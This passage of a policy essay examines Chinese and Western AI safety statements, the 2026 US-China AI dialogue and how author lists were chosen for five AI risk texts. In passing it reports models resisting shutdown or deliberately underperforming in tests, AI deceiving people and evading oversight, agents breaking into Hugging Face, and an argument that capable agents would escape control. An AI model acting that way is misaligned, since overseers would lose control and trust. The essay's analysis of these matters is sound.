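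Within nine months of the *Science* paper, two of its authors had helped to lead an association, apparently with Beijing's approval, whose launch document used language close to their own. This supports the claim that Chinese leaders listen to them, but the association's design supports the sceptics. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute started with a budget of 50 million pounds a year. The association did not test AI models itself, although some of its members did. Its website existed only in English, and its name put "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably supported the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

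They consider the scientists themselves genuinely worried. The same organisation can give the government a respected voice abroad and the scientists a platform for their warnings. But the government's motive matters more for the diplomatic argument, since only the government can restrict Chinese companies.

There is also little reason to think the *Science* paper led to the association. Singer and colleagues trace it to the creation of the British and American institutes in November 2023, which made some Chinese experts want one of their own. In June 2024 several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea after a comment from the American physicist Max Tegmark. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of a system for supervising AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to compete for the role. Singer and colleagues mention the *Science*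 paper only as an example of how outspoken Xue has been. The paper and the association most likely had a common cause in a small group of well-connected people who were already trying to put AI safety on China's agenda.

### What Chinese officials have said since

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its memo collects Chinese statements that point towards cooperation and leaves out contrary ones, so it is useful for finding out what officials have said but not for judging how typical those statements are.

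The most senior statement is from Xi himself, who said at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that China and others must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI is "always under human control". In September 2026 the committee that sets China's AI and cybersecurity standards wrote that AI was showing signs of "recursive self-improvement", in which systems help to build better systems, and that people might not be able to anticipate or control the result. It also covered reports of models that had resisted shutdown or deliberately performed badly in tests. The committee's document is more telling than a speech because it was written for people who decide what companies should check.

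These fears are close to those in the *Science* paper, and they come from people much more senior than four professors. The similarity does not show that the paper caused them, since Chinese officials had said similar things before it existed. In July 2023, three months before the preprint, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that mankind needed to be able to press a stop button. Xi's phrase about human control closely resembles the 2021 ethical norms, which came from the advisory body that Xue had chaired. If Xue influenced what Xi said in 2026, it was more likely through years of work inside the Chinese system than through an article in an American journal.

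Officials also had newer evidence to react to. By 2025, developers and researchers had documented AI systems that deceived people in tests or tried to avoid oversight, whereas "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" had described such behaviour mostly as a future possibility. The new evidence could make a government more worried even if it had never heard of the paper.

Some domestic action has accompanied these statements. Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by a government ministry. An earlier international version, from the Seoul summit, had only one Chinese signatory at first. This suggests that Chinese companies are more willing to accept safety measures presented as Chinese. But "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" called for binding rules and treated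 company commitments only as a stopgap until those rules were in place.

### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The diplomatic argument is that Beijing could accept joint limits, so its hardest test is negotiations between the US and Chinese governments. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Xi met President Donald Trump in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents.

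Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about how far such cooperation could go. They were discussing the channel, not the *Science* paper, but their views bear on whether joint limits are realistic. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel could stay useful even when relations were tense, if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information. Both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" calls for such rules, in one of the phrases missing from Tsinghua's translation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the talks to focus on accidents that caused serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

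Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official at the US National Security Council, was more sceptical. He said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. China was behind in AI but close enough to believe it could catch up, which gave it a reason to keep competing. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks. His view is a serious problem for the argument from the Chinese names because it could be right even if Yao and Xue were sincere and respected in Beijing. China's leaders could still decide that the drawbacks of slowing down were too great.

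Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This built on a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

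Before the trip, Bessent said the aims of the dialogue included preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways of testing advanced models, and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The aim of sharing testing methods is closest to the *Science* paper, which argued that current tests could not reliably rule out dangerous abilities. None of these aims would stop either country from building a more powerful system.

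The scientists signed the paper in 2023 and their governments followed three years later, but the reports point to more immediate causes for the agreement. The first talks were part of a trade negotiation, and a Treasury secretary spoke for the American side. In the months before the agreement, a group of autonomous AI agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and shown governments what such an incident might look like. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* places the understanding on AI among agreements on tariffs and investment, at a time when the two countries were still arguing about American restrictions on advanced chips. The scientists may have helped by giving officials on both sides a common vocabulary and people to consult, but showing that would take an official's own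 account or a document that cited their work.

At the Shenzhen meeting, the resistance to joint rules came from Washington. People who said that China would race anyway had expected it to come from Beijing. In Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report on the meeting, Xi calls for closer coordination, while Trump says that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and will not allow it. This weakens the usual objection only slightly, because as long as Washington refuses, Xi can ask for joint limits without having to show that China would keep to them.

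## Other ways of choosing the names on an AI risk statement

Between April 2024 and September 2026, Yoshua Bengio put his name to four other prominent texts on AI risk: an article by five academics, a report with an advisory panel that governments nominated, a set of research priorities from a conference in Singapore, and a paper whose authors include senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. His co-authors and advisers were selected differently each time, so comparing the texts gives some idea of what the organisers of the *Science* paper gained and gave up by their choice of names.

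### Five academics in the same journal

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), on a related danger, appeared in *Science* less than seven weeks before the 25-author paper. Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell co-wrote both. The earlier paper's other two authors were Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto and Michael Cohen, a research fellow at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Cohen led the group, according to the centre's notice, also titled *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024).

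All five authors listed only universities and research institutes in Berkeley, Toronto and Montreal as their affiliations, though Hadfield had advised OpenAI until the year before. None worked in China. Cohen, Russell and Hadfield all belonged to the Berkeley centre. The five were colleagues who worked on the same problem, which is enough to explain the list without appealing to diplomacy or credibility.

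Cohen and colleagues wrote about long-term planning agents, AI systems that choose their actions to achieve distant results. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing would probably not reveal this. They therefore propose banning developers from building agents that capable and tightly controlling the resources needed to build them.

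The shorter article's proposed ban is stricter than anything in the 25-author paper, under which developers could build very capable systems if they had a licence and a convincing safety case. This may be partly because five like-minded authors can agree on a ban more easily than 25, who need wording that suits the most cautious among them, such as Pieter Abbeel. But the shorter article also covers a narrower class of systems, and it is easier to call for a ban on one dangerous design than on powerful AI in general.

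The article also suggests that the organisers did not need a long author list to get into *Science*, which published these three pages by five North American academics. Two of the five were Bengio and Russell, though, and less famous authors might have had more trouble. The five could not offer any sign that the idea had support outside their own circle, let alone in China.

### An advisory panel nominated by governments

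The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Bengio led the work, and Sören Mindermann, one of the two organisers of the *Science* paper, became its scientific lead. They presented an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024, so delegates had two new texts on AI risk from Bengio, one commissioned by governments and one that he and his co-authors had written on their own initiative.

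*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), is the best outside account of how the report was produced. Representatives of 30 countries (including China), the EU and the United Nations sat on an advisory panel that could comment on drafts and publish disagreements. A separate group of senior advisers included people from industry, academia, government and civil society. Governments could choose who commented, but the British government had set the procedures alone, and it gave the chair, Bengio, full editorial control.

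The Irish representative published a short dissent that called the report's general tone "excessively negative". A government-appointed panel member could object in public and stay on the panel, whereas a critic of the *Science* paper could only have declined to sign it.

The panel was chosen before the interim report existed, so its members were not selected for agreeing with the text. That makes it meaningful that nearly all of them let the report pass without a published objection, though how meaningful depends on how closely they read it and what they were accepting. The report summarises research on what advanced AI can do, how well people can test and control it, and what harm it might cause, but it does not recommend policies. A government can accept such a summary far more easily than a demand that it spend a third of its AI research budget on safety.

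The panel also had gaps, though it was broader than the *Science* list. Pouget and colleagues point out that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The British rules confined the report to the risks of advanced, general-purpose AI, although many governments care at least as much about the benefits.

The second full edition, in February 2026, showed how a list that depends on governments can change for political reasons. Bengio was still chair, and about 30 countries and international organisations backed the report, including Britain and China. TIME reported that the United States, which had backed the previous edition, did not back this one, so the report lacked the support of the country with most of the leading AI developers. No government could have weakened the *Science* paper by withdrawing support, because none had been asked to give it.

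### Political legitimacy and scientific independence

Pouget and colleagues see the report as an example of a general difficulty. Governments are more likely to act on a scientific assessment they helped write, but their involvement slows the work and may distort it. Scientists who work without governments can be quick and frank, but governments can then ignore them.

Pouget and colleagues' main example of government involvement is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write its long reports, but representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The conclusions carry great weight in negotiations because governments cannot easily disown sentences they have accepted. However, a full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Pouget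 and colleagues think this danger is greatest where the evidence is most uncertain, for instance when scientists estimate how likely a future scenario is. Predictions about losing control of AI involve estimates of this kind.

Governments supply data to the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation and review its drafts, but they do not approve the text. Pouget and colleagues think this arrangement works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions of economic benefit and safety standards, but neither condition holds for AI.

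They conclude that no single body can do everything, and propose two reports. The United Nations, which was then preparing its own scientific panel, would produce a broad report every few years with close government involvement. Independent academics would write another at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and would control its text. The independent report would still need a host institution, and each of the three candidates they consider has drawbacks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has the most experience with such reports, but China could hardly join as an equal partner. The International Science Council is more inclusive and independent, but its funding is less secure.

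The *Science* paper is an extreme case of independence. Its authors answered to no government, so they could name a figure for safety spending, call for licences and get a first version out before Bletchley. An IPCC-style process begun on the same day would still be running. Pouget and colleagues give some reason to think such a text can matter without official standing. They cite the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned on its own, which influenced the UN's work because it was good and relevant. But the Stern Review was a very long economic analysis, and a four-page article depends much more on readers' trust in its authors.

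Pouget and colleagues put a note at the top of their 24-author paper stating that "authorship does not imply agreement with every point". This allowed people with different views to work on one paper. The same note would have undermined the *Science* paper, whose main appeal was that everyone on the list agreed.

### Participants at a conference in Singapore

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from a conference that the Singapore government hosted in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, and the text lists participants as contributors. A researcher mainly needed an invitation to the conference to be listed.

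Although the rule was new, six of the eight members of the committee that planned the conference had helped write the *Science* paper: Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song, Tegan Maharaj, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. This time they met with employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that the *Science* paper's supporters had been glad to leave out. Scientists from China also took part. So either Bengio and his colleagues had not concluded in 2023 that company researchers should never help write such texts, or they changed their minds within two years.

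The participants agreed on a research agenda that covers how to build trustworthy AI systems, assess their risks, and monitor them and intervene once people are using them. An employee of OpenAI and a professor at Tsinghua can both want better tests for dangerous abilities, whatever they think of licences or of each other's governments. Getting this agreement meant asking much less of anyone than the *Science* paper did. That paper would have made developers prove that their systems were safe, and it is hard to imagine a conference with so many company researchers agreeing to that by acclamation.

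Like the *Science* authors, the participants were not a random sample, so the "consensus" in the title may not extend to the rest of the field. The list is better evidence that people from rival companies and rival countries could work together on one text.

### Company scientists as authors in September 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) dropped the academic rule altogether in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a working paper published on 28 September 2026 by the University of Cambridge's Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each generation helps to build a better one, and years of progress take months or less. In some of the models they discuss, progress becomes ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra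 figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). A year's advances at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The paper has 22 authors, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Song, who also co-wrote the *Science* paper. The new list again has three Turing Award winners, Bengio, Hinton and the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, and this time all three won for work on AI. The authors from outside AI also work closer to the subject than Kahneman and Harari did. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, both study how technology affects society and the economy.

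At least four of the authors worked for large AI companies. Jakub Pachocki was chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz was chief scientific officer of Microsoft. Stan (2026) writes in *The window for action may close* that Song was both a professor at Berkeley and Meta's vice president of AI research, crediting the Wall Street Journal for the Meta job. Qubit mentions only her job at Meta. The publicity for the *Science* paper had presented her only as an academic.

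All the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so Pachocki's name does not commit OpenAI to anything, but it is still a stronger signal than another professor's would have been. The paper calls for governments to place auditors inside the leading companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. It also suggests a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. These measures would restrict Pachocki's and Clark's own employers. According to Stan, the paper also cites the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, which a company that controlled the text would probably have left out.

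A sceptic can reply that the warning is also good advertising. The authors estimate that, once AI reaches expert level in AI research, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, a prospect that may attract investors more than it alarms regulators. Some of the evidence also comes from the companies. The paper cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% in five months of 2026. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere* rightly cautions that the company's account of its own work is no independent check, and having an Anthropic co-founder among the authors does not change that.

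Citing these figures did not strictly require company authors, since Anthropic had published them. People inside a company can tell their co-authors whether a published number is misleading, but readers cannot see whether they did. Pouget and colleagues had suggested that a trusted intermediary collect company data, remove what is commercially sensitive and pass the rest to scientists. That would have given an independent report better evidence without putting anyone from the companies on the author list.

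The authors were open about the uncertainty. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists obstacles that they think could prevent an explosion, including limits on computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter are listed first, ahead of the company authors, so they probably led the work. Both are much less famous than Hinton or Pachocki, and reporters still focused on the well-known names. Qubit wrote that similar warnings had appeared before but that the author list gave this one special weight, much as TIME had written about the preprint three years earlier.

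The list looks weaker on China. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, names 12 of the 22 authors in its summary, and none of the 12 works in China. Yet the authors call for international agreements to slow AI progress if necessary, and for tools to verify that countries keep to them. When Bengio and colleagues called for international cooperation in 2024, their co-authors included Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao. Those four names were modest evidence that Beijing might listen, which the names of Pachocki and Clark don't provide. It may have become harder by 2026 to put American company scientists and Chinese professors on one list, though the Singapore organisers had done so only 17 months before.

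### Limits of the comparison

Of the five texts, the International AI Safety Report describes evidence, the Singapore document sets out research, and the other three call for government action. A text that calls for less can attract more varied names however they are chosen, so the government panel and the conference should not be credited with all of the breadth of their lists.

The break-in by OpenAI's agents could also have made Pachocki willing to sign something in 2026 that he would have refused in 2023, even if Brauner and Mindermann had invited him. But company leaders signed the extinction statement in 2023, so they were already willing to join a warning then, at least if it proposed no policies.

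Bengio had a part in all five lists, and Song or Russell in most of them, so the lists are closer to one circle of people arranged in five ways than to five independent warnings. There is also only one example of each rule, so it is impossible to tell how much of any difference came from the rule and how much from the people who used it.

| Text | Who chose the names | Who was eligible | People based in China | Company employees | Gained | Lost |
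|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, April 2024 | Probably the authors themselves | Colleagues working on the problem | None | None | A short, strict proposal | Any sign of wider support |
| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, May 2024 | Probably Brauner, Mindermann and Bengio | Mostly eminent academics who agreed with the text | Four | A few, one at a leading developer | Firm policies with Chinese and Western names behind them | Dissent, official standing |
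| International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026 | Governments, for the advisory panel | Experts whom a participating government would nominate | Yes | As advisers | Official standing, published dissent | Policy recommendations, protection from politics |
| *The Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | The conference organisers | Invited participants | Yes | Yes | Agreement between rivals | Demands on companies and governments |
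| *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, September 2026 | Probably Chan and Winter | Academics and company scientists, in a personal capacity | None among the 12 authors named in the summary | At least four | Company scientists asking for limits on their employers | Distance from industry, evidence of Chinese support |
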